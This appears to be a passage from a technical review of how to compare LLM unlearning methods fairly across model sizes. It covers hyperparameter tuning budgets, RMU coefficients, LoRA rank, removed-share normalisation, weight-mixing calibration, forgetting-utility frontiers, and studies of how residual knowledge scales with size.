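Their sweeps don't isolate the effect of size, because training conditions also differed between models. Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B trained for twenty epochs and Gemma-3-12B for ten. The Llama and Gemma runs also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them. In principle this shouldn't change the result, but switching it on gave entirely different unlearning trajectories with the same settings and seed. Larger models need such memory-saving techniques most, so a comparison of sizes should use them on every model or on none.

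### RMU's layer and steering coefficient

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) finds that RMU's forget loss fails to converge when the activation's norm (its length) exceeds $c$, the length of the random target vector. As a result, RMU works less well in the middle and late layers.

The same problem can arise between models, because one coefficient can require different changes to their activations. Suppose that $c = 20$, and that forget text produces activations of norm 10 in one model and 100 in another. The target is twice as long as the activation in the first model but a fifth as long in the second, where training has to shrink the activation by 80% as well as change its direction.

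Dang and colleagues also measured how strongly later layers react to noise $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ added to an earlier activation $h$. If $g$ stands for the layers in between, their measure is

$$\Phi=\frac{\lVert g(h+\boldsymbol{\xi})-g(h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(h)\rVert^2}.$$

Sensitivity to disturbance fell with layer depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and it differed between the three models. A less sensitive layer needs a larger disturbance to make the output equally random, which is a second reason why one coefficient doesn't suit every layer or model.

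Their remedy, adaptive RMU, ties the target's length to the original activation. In the notation of *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the two targets are

$$\text{RMU: } c\,\mathbf{u},\qquad \text{adaptive RMU: } \beta\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{z}_{\text{ref}}$ is the activation before unlearning and $\beta$ is a multiple (unrelated to NPO's $\beta$). With $\beta=2$, the target is twice as long as the activation in both models of the example. Dang and colleagues found that this version works in most layers and needs no extra compute. When comparing models, it makes more sense to start from the same $\beta$ than from the same $c$. The retain weight, the learning rate and the layer still need tuning.

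Tuned coefficients can vary erratically across models and datasets. *REVS* (2024) reports RMU settings tuned separately for Llama-3-8B and GPT-J-6B, always at layer 7. For removing social security numbers, the chosen coefficient was 1 on Llama and 1,000 on GPT-J. For email addresses, it was 1,000 on Llama and 0.16 on GPT-J. Perhaps the best coefficient depends on the model and the data together, or perhaps many values work about equally well and the search happened to land on these. Plotting the score against the coefficient would show which explanation is right.

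The layer should at least scale with the model's depth. On the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, Dorna and colleagues tried layers 6, 11 and 16. The equivalents in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B are roughly layers 10, 19 and 28.

### Adapter rank and the 32B result

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to remove facts about 250 real people, places, films and other entities from two sizes of model, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They compared the sizes using four methods (gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and training on refusals), training on either text or images and testing on either, for a total of sixteen comparisons. They used rank-32 adapters at both sizes and chose the learning rate for each method and model.

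Because the 32B model started with higher accuracy, Liu and colleagues expressed each drop as a percentage of the model's original accuracy. The 32B model lost a smaller share in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.02 to 2.76 percentage points. The largest gap was for refusal training with text used for both training and testing, which removed 25.0% of the 8B model's accuracy and 22.3% of the 32B model's. The smallest gaps, all below half a point, came from training on text and testing on images, where neither model lost more than 9%.

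Liu and colleagues interpret this as greater resistance to fixed-rank LoRA. The result could come from the larger model or from the fixed rank. For a square weight matrix of width $d$, a rank-32 adapter has $64/d$ as many entries as the matrix, which is 1.6% at the 8B model's width of 4,096 and 1.25% at the 32B model's width of 5,120. Rank 40 would give the 32B model the same share as the 8B model. The difference is modest, although nobody knows whether this share limits forgetting.

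The kind of update mattered more than model size in these experiments. On the 8B model, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the forget set by 3.8 to 13.2 points more than LoRA did. In the runs that used NPO and text, full fine-tuning removed 41% of the original accuracy and LoRA removed 27%, while the gap between the two model sizes was under three points. There was no full fine-tuning run at 32B.

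The 32B model forgot slightly less, but its proportional loss on retained facts was 0.05 to 0.85 points larger. An update that was simply too small should have reduced both the forgetting and the damage, so it doesn't seem to explain the result. Too low a rank could still be responsible if it stops the adapter from separating the facts to remove from the facts to keep. The training text is another possible cause. Qwen3-VL-8B generated the forget passages for its whole family, so the 32B model was unlearning facts in another model's wording.

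The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models resist forgetting. A better test would train both sizes at ranks 32, 64 and 128, with several seeds and a new learning-rate search at each rank. If the 32B model caught up at higher ranks, the adapter would have been the limit. The scaling parameter should rise with the rank, because LoRA multiplies its update by the scaling parameter divided by the rank (64/32 = 2 in this study), and doubling the rank alone would halve that multiplier.

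### Searching at one size or at every size

Tuning a large model takes the least compute when you search for settings on a small model and reuse them. Yüce and colleagues ran 50 trials per method on Llama-3.2-1B, starting from each method's published settings, then retuned only the learning rate for Llama-3.1-8B. This assumes that the other settings, such as loss weights, transfer from 1B to 8B, which is plausible for two Llama models with similar training recipes but much less so between families.

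Even this limited tuning improved RMU's ranking. On the 8B model, Yüce and colleagues scored each method by the percentage of forget-set performance it removed minus the percentage of retained performance it lost. RMU scored 85.9, compared with 62.8 for SimNPO and 91.7 for their own method. They attribute RMU's lower ranking in earlier work to limited tuning in those studies.

Chew and colleagues instead tuned each method separately on each model, but they didn't try all combinations of settings. They chose RMU's coefficient at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and then settled on $5\times10^{-5}$, where a different coefficient might have been better. They also used a single seed.

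Scholten and colleagues gave every method 100 configurations, with five seeds each on Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B. On Gemma-3-12B they used one seed and left out DPO and NPO because the extra reference model required too many resources. Coverage still differed between methods. Gradient ascent was tested with learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, while NPO's learning rate stayed at $10^{-5}$ and only $\lambda$ and $\beta$ varied. Partial model collapse had different search ranges for Phi-1.5 and the two larger models, but each competing method used the same grid across models.

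A reasonable compromise is to run the full hyperparameter search at two sizes in each family. If only the best learning rate differs between them, the other settings can probably be reused at the remaining sizes. If the best retain weight also differs, it needs retuning too.

### Choosing the best run

A search needs a rule for picking the winner. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 trials on Llama-3.2-1B and chose the trial with the highest harmonic mean of two scores,

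$$S=\frac{2MU}{M+U}.$$

The memorisation score $M$ is higher when the model reproduces less of the forget set. It is the harmonic mean of four measures, each first subtracted from 1. One of them, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer a user has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. The utility score $U$ combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers to forget-set questions, relative to the model before unlearning.

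An untouched model has $M=0$ and $U=1$, so its harmonic mean is 0, whereas its arithmetic mean would be 0.5. For refusal training, the same formula can combine one minus the harmful compliance rate with one minus the over-refusal rate.

Dorna and colleagues did not use privacy scores to select settings, because computing them requires a retrained reference model and held-out data that the model has never seen, drawn from the same distribution as the forget set. A developer with a real unlearning request usually has neither, and one who had the retrained model could use it instead. Selecting settings with these scores would therefore make a method look better than it could be in practice. It could also distort comparisons between sizes, since a researcher might be able to train the reference model at 1B but not at 70B, and would then select settings by different rules at each size. Privacy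 scores are still useful for evaluating the final models.

The drawback of selecting without a reference is that $S$ does not penalise a model for forgetting too much. Gradient difference ranked first of eight methods on $S$, with $M=0.97$, $U=0.79$ and $S=0.87$, but last once Dorna and colleagues added privacy to the final ranking. The retrained reference, which is the ideal result, has $M=0.31$ and $U=0.99$, so its $S$ would be only 0.47. When comparing models, it is safer to fix the level of forgetting first and then pick the run with the best utility at that level, as the next section explains.

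Tuning on a cheap score can also lead to choosing the wrong run. Yüce and colleagues tuned on extraction strength because one full evaluation with a language model as judge cost about $180. Two methods scored 0.712 and 0.717 on extraction strength, but 35.4 and 78.1 out of 100 on the judge-based evaluation, which also used rephrased questions. The expensive evaluation is worth running on a few configurations at each model size to check that the cheap score ranks them in the same order.

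### A protocol with an equal budget

The following plan uses 30 training runs per model for each method:

1. Fix the data, batch size, optimiser, numerical precision and memory-saving techniques for all models. Use either LoRA or full fine-tuning throughout.
2. Measure each original model's scores and, for RMU, its activation norms at the same relative depths. This needs no training.
3. Spend 12 runs on four learning rates and three retain weights. Keep the learning rate constant within each run and save checkpoints along the way, so that the same runs also show the effect of the number of steps.
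4. Spend 6 runs extending the grid if the best value is at its edge, or filling in around the best value if not.
5. Spend 6 runs on the method's own settings, such as NPO's $\beta$ or the layer and multiple in adaptive RMU.
6. Repeat the two best configurations with three new seeds each, and choose the one with the better average.
7. Evaluate the chosen configuration on questions that played no part in the search, and publish all 30 results with the grids.

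Every model must get the same tuning budget because trying more configurations tends to raise the best score by chance alone. Suppose that the scores of different configurations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 5 will on average be 3.5 points above the mean, and the best of 30 will be 6.1 points above it. If the 7B model gets 30 runs and the 72B model gets 5, the larger model has an average disadvantage of 2.6 points that is unrelated to its size. A group that can't do 30 runs at 72B should use fewer at every size.

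### Signs of bad tuning

Collapsed output usually means that the learning rate is too high or the retain weight too low. MMLU scores may not reveal it, because choosing among four options doesn't require fluent text. Yüce and colleagues used a method called JensUn to cut Llama-3.1-8B's forget-set score by 98%, while its MMLU score fell only from 66.6% to 65.3%. But the model's text had become highly repetitive, and its win rate was 11% when a judge compared it with the original model. A tuning run should therefore include free-form answers, and a person should read a few of them.

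Another bad sign is a similar loss on the forget and retain sets. In Chew and colleagues' search on LLaVA-1.5-7B, many configurations made the model worse overall, damaging retained knowledge about as much as the target knowledge.

If a model forgets almost nothing, the first thing to check is whether the best learning rate is at the edge of the search grid. It was in 12 of the 16 searches by Chew and colleagues. KL Min removed 45% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on forget questions with images but only 2.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. This gap may reflect the learning rates as well as the model families. The chosen rate was the highest in the grid for both models, but that was $5\times10^{-5}$ for LLaVA and $2\times10^{-5}$ for Qwen3-VL, so Qwen3-VL was never tested at the rate that worked on LLaVA.

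## Measuring utility loss at equal forgetting

Even with good settings for each model, utility losses aren't directly comparable, because they also depend on how much each model forgets. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, unlearned hazardous knowledge from Qwen3-8B with a method called LOCUS and varied the share of parameters it could edit. At 1%, the average WMDP score fell from 62.1% to 41.2%, and the model kept 96.1% of its utility on general benchmarks. At 5%, WMDP fell to 38.8% and the model kept 91.8%. The additional 2.4-point drop in WMDP more than doubled the utility loss, from 3.9% to 8.2%. Two studies of the same model could therefore report utility losses that differ by about a factor of two if one stopped at a WMDP score of 41% and the other at 39%.

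### A common scale for forgetting

Models also start with different amounts of knowledge, so a drop of 20 points can be most of what one model knew and half of what another did. The removed share corrects for this:

$$\text{removed share}=\frac{\text{before}-\text{after}}{\text{before}-\text{chance}}.$$

It is 0 if the score hasn't changed and 1 if the model does no better than guessing.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, getting each guess right with probability $c$. Its accuracy is $k+(1-k)c$, so $k=(\text{accuracy}-c)/(1-c)$. The removed share is then the fraction of the known answers that the model has lost. This is only an approximation, because real models also have partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two of four options.

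Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, used their unlearning method, PINT, to lower Llama-3-70B's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 53.0% to 27.6%. This removed 91% of the model's score above chance (25.4 of 28.0 points). Its MMLU score fell from 75.2% to 75.0%, which is within the variation between their three seeds. A 70B model can therefore lose most of its measured cybersecurity knowledge with almost no effect on MMLU. The result doesn't show that this is easier at 70B than at 8B, because they tested no smaller Llama 3 model on WMDP. They also used only one method, one hazardous domain and one utility test at 70B.

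Weak models need a competence screen partly because their removed share is noisy. A one-point error in the final score changes the removed share by 10 percentage points for a model that started at 35%, but by only 3.6 points for the 70B model.

If a retrained reference model exists, its score should replace chance in the formula, because a model that never saw the forget set can still get some answers right. In the MUSE news experiment, for example, NPO with a retain loss removed 9.3 points of the 30.8-point gap between the original and retrained models, or 30%.

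### The same correction for utility

Utility loss needs the same correction. If two hypothetical models each lose 5 points on MMLU, where chance is 25%, the one that started at 45% loses a quarter of its 20 points above chance, while the one that started at 80% loses one eleventh of its 55. Even a 2-point loss in the weaker model would be proportionally slightly larger (10%) than the stronger model's 5-point loss (9%).

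Many papers divide the new score by the old one without first subtracting the score expected from guessing (chance), which makes the damage look smaller. In Das and Roy's experiments, gradient ascent on all parameters lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 67.4% to 56.8%. By simple division, the model kept 84% of its utility. But it lost 25% of its score above chance, and simple division would credit a model that guessed every answer with keeping 37% of its utility. It is best to report the loss in points as well, since users may care more about the number of extra wrong answers than about the proportion of utility lost.

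### Calibration by mixing weights

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, approach the problem from the other side, by equalising retention and comparing forgetting. They mix the weights from before unlearning, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, with the weights after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

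At $\alpha=0$ this is the original model and at $\alpha=1$ the unlearned one. They look for the largest $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$\text{ES}(\text{retain set};\theta_\alpha)>\tau\,\text{ES}(\text{retain set};\theta_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$ is the fraction of the original retention to preserve, and then compare the mixed models on the forget set. ES is extraction strength. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer before it completes the rest word for word, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

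They call the procedure unlearning with control (UWC) and used it to compare six methods on TOFU with two models, Phi-1.5 (1.3B) and Llama-2-7B. The table shows the percentage of extraction strength removed after calibration, with zero as the floor, for forget sets of 1, 5 and 10% of TOFU's fictional authors. KL is the KL Min method from the previous section, and preference optimisation trains the model to prefer "I don't know".

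| Method | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 37 | 47 | 53 | 83 | 9 | 41 |
| Gradient difference | 42 | 26 | 7 | 96 | 56 | 88 |
| KL | 64 | 33 | 7 | 94 | 88 | 66 |
| Preference optimisation | −1 | 19 | −4 | 70 | 29 | 11 |
| NPO | 79 | 33 | 34 | 68 | 86 | 55 |
| RMU | 22 | 24 | 2 | 37 | 48 | 9 |

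The best method differs between the two models for every size of forget set. Llama-2-7B has the larger removed share in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is harder in smaller models. But the calibration was only approximate. On average, the Llama models kept about 91% of their original extraction strength on the retain set and the Phi models about 95%, and this larger loss allowed Llama to forget more. The two models also come from different families, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

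Mixing needs no further training, and retention changes smoothly with $\alpha$. By contrast, Wang and colleagues often couldn't reach the retention they wanted by tuning hyperparameters, even with many attempts. With LoRA, the mixed layer is $W_0+\alpha BA$, so mixing only requires multiplying the adapter's output by $\alpha$.

However, mixing can hide how badly a method behaves by itself. Before calibration, gradient ascent brought extraction strength close to zero on both the forget set and the retain set, which made the models useless. After calibration, it looks reasonable in several columns of the table. Someone could deploy the mixed model, but its score describes gradient ascent plus mixing. Gentler training might also have worked better than mixing with a collapsed model.

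Calibration makes models equal only on the score used to calibrate them. Two models with the same extraction strength on TOFU's retained authors may still differ in arithmetic ability. The choice of forget score can also change which method appears to forget more. With the 1% forget set on Llama-2-7B, gradient difference had a lower extraction strength than gradient ascent on the original answers (0.03 against 0.13), but a higher one on paraphrased answers (0.19 against 0.02).

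Dorna and colleagues criticise another part of UWC, the test that Wang and colleagues used to choose extraction strength. That test checks whether a metric's scores before and after various attacks lie roughly on a straight line. A metric could pass it without measuring knowledge well, so Dorna and colleagues also checked whether each metric could separate 30 models trained on the forget-set facts from 30 models that weren't. They also compared the effect of relearning on an unlearned model with its effect on a retrained one. Extraction strength still ranked first of the 12 metrics they tested, so their results support the choice of metric despite their criticism of the test.

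To compare utility loss between model sizes, one can use the same mixing but fix forgetting instead of retention, choosing $\alpha$ for each model so that the removed share is, say, 80%, and then measuring utility. If forgetting rises steadily with $\alpha$, six evaluations that each halve the remaining interval will find $\alpha$ to within 1/64. Wang and colleagues plotted this relationship for four methods on their two models, but not for RMU, so it is worth checking the curve before relying on it elsewhere.

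### Stopping at the same forget score

A more direct approach is to unlearn every model until it reaches the same score on the forget target. Das and Roy come close to this by reporting utility for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Phi-4-mini-instruct at an average WMDP accuracy of roughly 39–40%.

LOCUS first looks for the parts of the model that matter most for the hazardous knowledge. It swaps activations between matched hazardous and harmless prompts and measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes. Within the selected layers, it finds the directions that best distinguish the two kinds of prompt, removes their overlap with directions used for ordinary text, and collects the result in a matrix $Q$. It then changes each weight matrix to

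$$W' = W(I-\lambda QQ^\top),$$

which weakens the layer's response to those directions by a fraction $\lambda$. Finally, it runs 100 steps of training to forget, leaving out the parts of each update that would most affect retained data.

Das and Roy compared LOCUS with gradient ascent, gradient difference and an unnamed representation-based method. The last column below shows what share of its above-chance MMLU score each model lost.

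| Model | Method | WMDP after | Removed share | MMLU before | MMLU after | MMLU share lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 60% | 67.4% | 56.8% | 25% |
| | Gradient difference | 41.3% | 56% | 67.4% | 60.2% | 17% |
| | Representation-based | 42.9% | 52% | 67.4% | 62.5% | 12% |
| | LOCUS | 38.9% | 63% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Gradient ascent | 40.2% | 55% | 62.8% | 52.1% | 28% |
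| | Gradient difference | 41.9% | 50% | 62.8% | 55.4% | 20% |
| | Representation-based | 43.3% | 46% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 13% |
| | LOCUS | 39.9% | 56% | 62.8% | 59.6% | 8% |
| Phi-4-mini | Gradient ascent | 41.3% | 49% | 60.5% | 51.2% | 26% |
| | Gradient difference | 41.8% | 47% | 60.5% | 54.1% | 18% |
| | Representation-based | 43.7% | 41% | 60.5% | 55.9% | 13% |
| | LOCUS | 40.7% | 50% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 8% |

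The matching is loose, with WMDP averages from 38.9% to 43.7%. Das and Roy chose the LOCUS setting with the best utility among those that achieved at least 90% of the greatest forgetting in a sweep, rather than stopping at a preset score. Their main result doesn't depend on close matching, because LOCUS forgot more than every other method on each model and also lost less accuracy on MMLU. The representation-based method is harder to compare with gradient ascent, because it lost about half as much accuracy on MMLU but also forgot less.

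Even if unlearning brought every model to the same final score, the models would have lost different shares of their above-chance scores. At exactly 40%, Qwen would have lost 60% of its above-chance score and Phi 53%, because Qwen started higher. With LOCUS, Gemma and Phi both lost about 8% of their above-chance MMLU score, but Phi forgot less. If both had forgotten the same share, Phi would probably have lost more on MMLU than Gemma.

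Whether to match models on final score or on the share of knowledge removed depends on the question. A regulator who wants no model to score above 40% cares about the final score. Someone who wants to know whether size makes knowledge harder to remove should match the share removed. For a target of 60%, that means stopping Qwen at a score of 39.8%, Gemma at 38.5% and Phi at 37.7%. The two rules give the same stopping score when the target is chance level.

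Those WMDP scores are also well above chance. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, Qwen3-8B still knew about 19% of the answers after LOCUS, compared with 49% before. The small utility losses at this level don't show how much utility a model would lose if its score were lowered to about 28%, as PINT did with the 70B model. The sweep at the start of this section suggests that the loss can grow quickly. The stopping point also affects comparisons of methods. When Das and Roy applied all the methods weakly, every model kept about 97–99% of its utility, and the methods were hard to tell apart.

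Das and Roy's numbers have two smaller problems. They tested on a fifth of the WMDP questions in each domain, which leaves about 80 for chemistry, so a score near 39% on a single split has a sampling error of about 5 points. Their overall utility figures also don't always match the formula they give. For gradient ascent on Qwen3-8B, averaging the five benchmark ratios gives about 79% retained utility, but they report 87.4%. The LOCUS figure of 95.8% does match, so the error understates LOCUS's lead. The individual benchmark scores are safer to use than the overall figures.

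### Comparing whole frontiers

Comparing models at a single stopping point can favour whichever model happens to do well there. The alternative is to run many settings on each model and plot the best utility at each level of forgetting, a curve called the forgetting-utility frontier. Shkabrii and colleagues used this frontier to compare PINT with six other methods.

PINT is convenient for this because one number, $\lambda$, controls how strongly the model forgets. Its forget loss measures how much the activation in the final layer reveals about the next token:

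$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens to forget in a batch. The matrix $K$ contains the similarity of the activations at each pair of positions, $L$ has a 1 where two positions have the same next token and a 0 elsewhere, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The loss is high when positions with similar activations tend to be followed by the same token. PINT minimises $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ plus a penalty for changing activations on the retain set, so a larger $\lambda$ generally moves the model further along the frontier.

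Shkabrii and colleagues summarise each frontier by the area under it. They rescale forgetting so that 0 is the original model and 1 is the target, which is chance on WMDP and the retrained model on TOFU and MUSE. On multiple-choice tests this is the removed share. If run $i$ reaches forgetting $s_i$ and keeps a fraction $u_i$ of utility, the area is

$$A=\int_0^1 \max\{u_i: s_i\ge s\}\,ds.$$

Suppose three runs on an invented model remove 50, 80 and 100% of the target and keep 98, 95 and 80% of utility. The area is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.935. A second model could keep all its utility up to 80% forgetting but only 67.5% at complete forgetting. It would have the same area, even though the first model is clearly better for a developer who needs complete removal.

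Across the benchmarks, PINT had an average area of 0.95, and the best of the other methods reached 0.90. The gap looks small partly because the area counts weak forgetting as much as strong forgetting, and most methods do well when they forget little. The gap was much larger at full forgetting in a test with "Gaussian poisons", random noise added to some training sequences during pretraining. A statistical test can detect whether a model has trained on that noise. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of utility, compared with 63% for the best of the other methods.

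A frontier keeps the best result at each level of forgetting, so adding runs can only improve it. Methods therefore need equal numbers of runs to be compared fairly, as in a hyperparameter search. In the Gaussian-poison test, Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method nine runs and evaluated each run every 25 steps. On the other benchmarks, they extended each method's search until it covered the whole range of forgetting, which took about 2,400 settings and 2,000 GPU-hours in total. This shows each method more fully but doesn't fix the number of runs. They also used one seed for all the runs in a benchmark, so a lucky run can raise part of a frontier.

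The utility loss also depends on how forgetting is measured. On MUSE news articles, every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained model. When forgetting was measured by whether the model could reproduce the articles word for word, PINT matched the retrained model while keeping 91% of utility, compared with 83% for gradient ascent and 68% for RMU.

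Reading each frontier at a few removed shares fixed in advance, such as 50, 80 and 90%, is more useful for comparing models than relying on the area. The 30 tuning runs per model already supply the points, and mixing weights can fill the gaps between them. The table should include models that never reach 90% and mark them as such, because dropping them would leave only the models that were easy to unlearn.

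### Which utility tests to include

MMLU alone can miss serious damage to knowledge close to the forget set. Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. Both RMU and PINT reduced accuracy on occupations to near chance, which was 12.5% with eight possible answers. But RMU also lowered accuracy on majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. RMU pushes all forget-set activations towards the same vector, which makes it hard to separate two facts about one person. For WMDP, one test of nearby knowledge is to unlearn one domain and measure the others. When Das and Roy unlearned biology from Qwen3-8B, its cybersecurity score fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% and its chemistry score from 59.9% to 59.3%. Harmless biology questions would be a stricter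 test because they are closer to what the model has to forget.

MMLU is best at measuring general knowledge, and it is worth keeping because nearly every study reports it. TOFU's utility score is less suitable as a general measure because it includes questions about retained authors that some methods use for training. For this reason, NPO and another method, UNDIAL, scored higher on it than the original model. Shkabrii and colleagues counted anything above the original score as 100%. It would be better to test on questions that none of the methods trained on.

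A test of reasoning should require the model to write out several steps. Das and Roy used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, but both are multiple-choice. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Dorna and colleagues' software supports, requires a worked answer, which a model can rarely guess. However, GSM8K is a poor choice for the smallest base models, which may solve almost none of the problems even before unlearning.

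Fluency can be measured with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. On Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 76%, from 8.42 to 14.85, while LOCUS raised it by 6%. Because tokenizers differ between families, comparisons across families are best made with loss per byte of text, which can be calculated from perplexity. The model's answers about the forget set need a separate check, and Dorna and colleagues use a classifier that detects gibberish. In one of Shkabrii and colleagues' examples, a model unlearned with PINT answered a question about a forgotten author with a string of broken words, even though PINT ran at a moderate strength where its average forget score was close to the retrained model's.

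## How unlearning results change with model size

Larger models seem to lose less general ability during unlearning, but it is unclear whether they forget more or less than smaller ones. Three studies found more leftover knowledge in larger models, and one found about the same amount at every size. Another, on image classifiers, found that larger networks usually unlearn better. Few of these studies compared models that had forgotten equal amounts, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in their tests and settings.

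### Similar residual knowledge in four Qwen2.5 models

Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on TOFU's fictitious authors, then used SimNPO and their own method, MASC, to make the models forget a tenth of those authors. MASC lowers the score of each token in an answer to be forgotten only while that token still scores clearly higher than the model's ten most likely alternatives. Training stops automatically once enough tokens no longer score clearly higher.

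Answers were scored with ROUGE, which measures an answer's word overlap with the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the score grew in proportion to model size raised to the power 0.269 on the original questions and 0.111 on rephrased ones. Going from 0.5B to 7B parameters therefore roughly doubled the score on the original questions but raised it by only about a third on the rephrased ones.

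After unlearning, both scores stayed almost flat as model size increased. The exponents were −0.004 and 0.019 for SimNPO, and 0.018 and −0.041 for MASC. TOFU's utility score still rose with size, with exponents of 0.149 for SimNPO and 0.157 for MASC. For SimNPO, the fitted utility score rises from about 0.42 at 0.5B to 0.62 at 7B. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that residual knowledge hardly depends on size, while larger models keep more utility.

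The fits to the forget scores have low $R^2$ values, between 0.34 and 0.45. However, $R^2$ measures how much of the variation a trend explains, so it is low for a nearly flat trend even when the points lie close to the line. The 95% interval for SimNPO's exponent on the original questions, calculated from the $R^2$ and the four model sizes, is about −0.02 to 0.01. MASC's scores are similar across models partly because its stopping rule is designed to reach the same condition in each one.

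A flat score can also mean that every model has reached the floor, which is above zero because ROUGE gives some credit to a wrong answer that shares words with the right one. In the same paper, a Llama-2-7B model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0.40, and the unlearned Qwen models scored about 0.38 to 0.41. If the floor for Qwen is similar, all four sizes ended up near the score of a model that was never trained on the answers. In that case, the larger models lost more knowledge because they started with more. The 7B Qwen model started close to the maximum of 1 and the 0.5B model at about half that, so SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score by roughly 0.6 and the 0.5B model's by roughly 0.1.

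The utility result needs more care, because higher utility after unlearning is not the same as a smaller loss. Di Gennaro and colleagues give the utility of each Qwen model after unlearning but not before it. Suppose that utility was proportional to $N^b$ before unlearning and to $N^{0.15}$ afterwards, with $N$ the model size. The share of utility that a model keeps is then proportional to

$$\frac{N^{0.15}}{N^{b}}=N^{0.15-b},$$

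so the loss shrinks with size only if $b$ is below 0.15. It could easily be higher. Part of the utility score comes from questions about the retained authors, whom the models learned in the same fine-tuning run as the forgotten ones, and recall of the fine-tuned answers grew with exponents of 0.27 and 0.11. The Qwen experiment therefore shows that larger models are better after unlearning, but not that unlearning costs them less.

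### Forgotten questions and remembered biographies

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether a fact unlearned in one form survives in another. They trained four GPT-2 models (20M, 50M, 124M and 210M parameters) from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. The models also learned to answer questions about the other half, scoring around 80%. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest.

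They then made the models unlearn one attribute at a time, such as the employer, using only question-answer pairs, and tested them on the questions and on completing sentences from the biographies. In the 20M model, the score on the questions fell below 20% for both frequent and infrequent people, but the model kept about 20 points more of its biography score for the frequent ones.

Larger models stopped answering the questions but could still complete more of the biographies than smaller ones could, so the gap between the two tests widened with model size. This happened with both gradient ascent and SimNPO, averaged over four attributes and three seeds. Training the models to reply "I don't know" was an even clearer case of hiding the facts, since the biography score never fell below 98%.

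The training settings differed between models, which weakens this result a little. After a search, Krishnan and colleagues used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and a retain weight of 20 for the two smaller models, and $8\times10^{-5}$ and 25 for the two larger ones. A lower learning rate and a higher retain weight could preserve the biographies by themselves. But the 210M model is four times as wide as the 20M one, and a wider layer moves further at the same learning rate, so its training wasn't necessarily gentler. The cleanest comparisons are 20M with 50M and 124M with 210M, because the models in each pair had the same settings.

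They also tested how a fact's frequency in the pretraining data affects unlearning. They used OLMo-7B because its pretraining data is open, so they could count, for example, how often a country and its capital appear within 200 tokens of each other. The median count was about 1.7 million for frequent capitals and 4,900 for rare ones. Rare facts disappeared faster and more completely. When the model stopped giving the answer to a question about a frequent fact, it still scored at least 99% on judging whether that answer was true. This matters for size comparisons because a larger model may have learned the same fact more firmly, much as if it had seen it more often.

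### Popular and rare facts in Llama 3

*The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied how fact frequency and model size together affect unlearning. Its benchmark, UNLamb, has 11,600 questions about real facts, ranked by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters on all the questions, then unlearned either the most popular or the least popular tenth. They used the same learning rate, adapter rank and number of epochs for all three sizes, and a single seed.

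Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove without damaging other knowledge, and that this problem grows with size. Their ROUGE scores are as follows:

| Facts removed | Method | Forget set, 1B | 3B | 8B | Retain set, 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Popular | Before unlearning | 0.456 | 0.816 | 1.000 | 0.129 | 0.341 | 0.989 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.191 | 0.077 | 0.088 | 0.409 |
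| | Gradient difference | 0.325 | 0.525 | 0.998 | 0.122 | 0.322 | 0.990 |
| | NPO | 0.129 | 0.535 | 0.411 | 0.090 | 0.127 | 0.831 |
| | RMU | 0.354 | 0.532 | 0.882 | 0.101 | 0.247 | 0.596 |
| Rare | Before unlearning | 0.160 | 0.211 | 0.969 | 0.129 | 0.341 | 0.989 |
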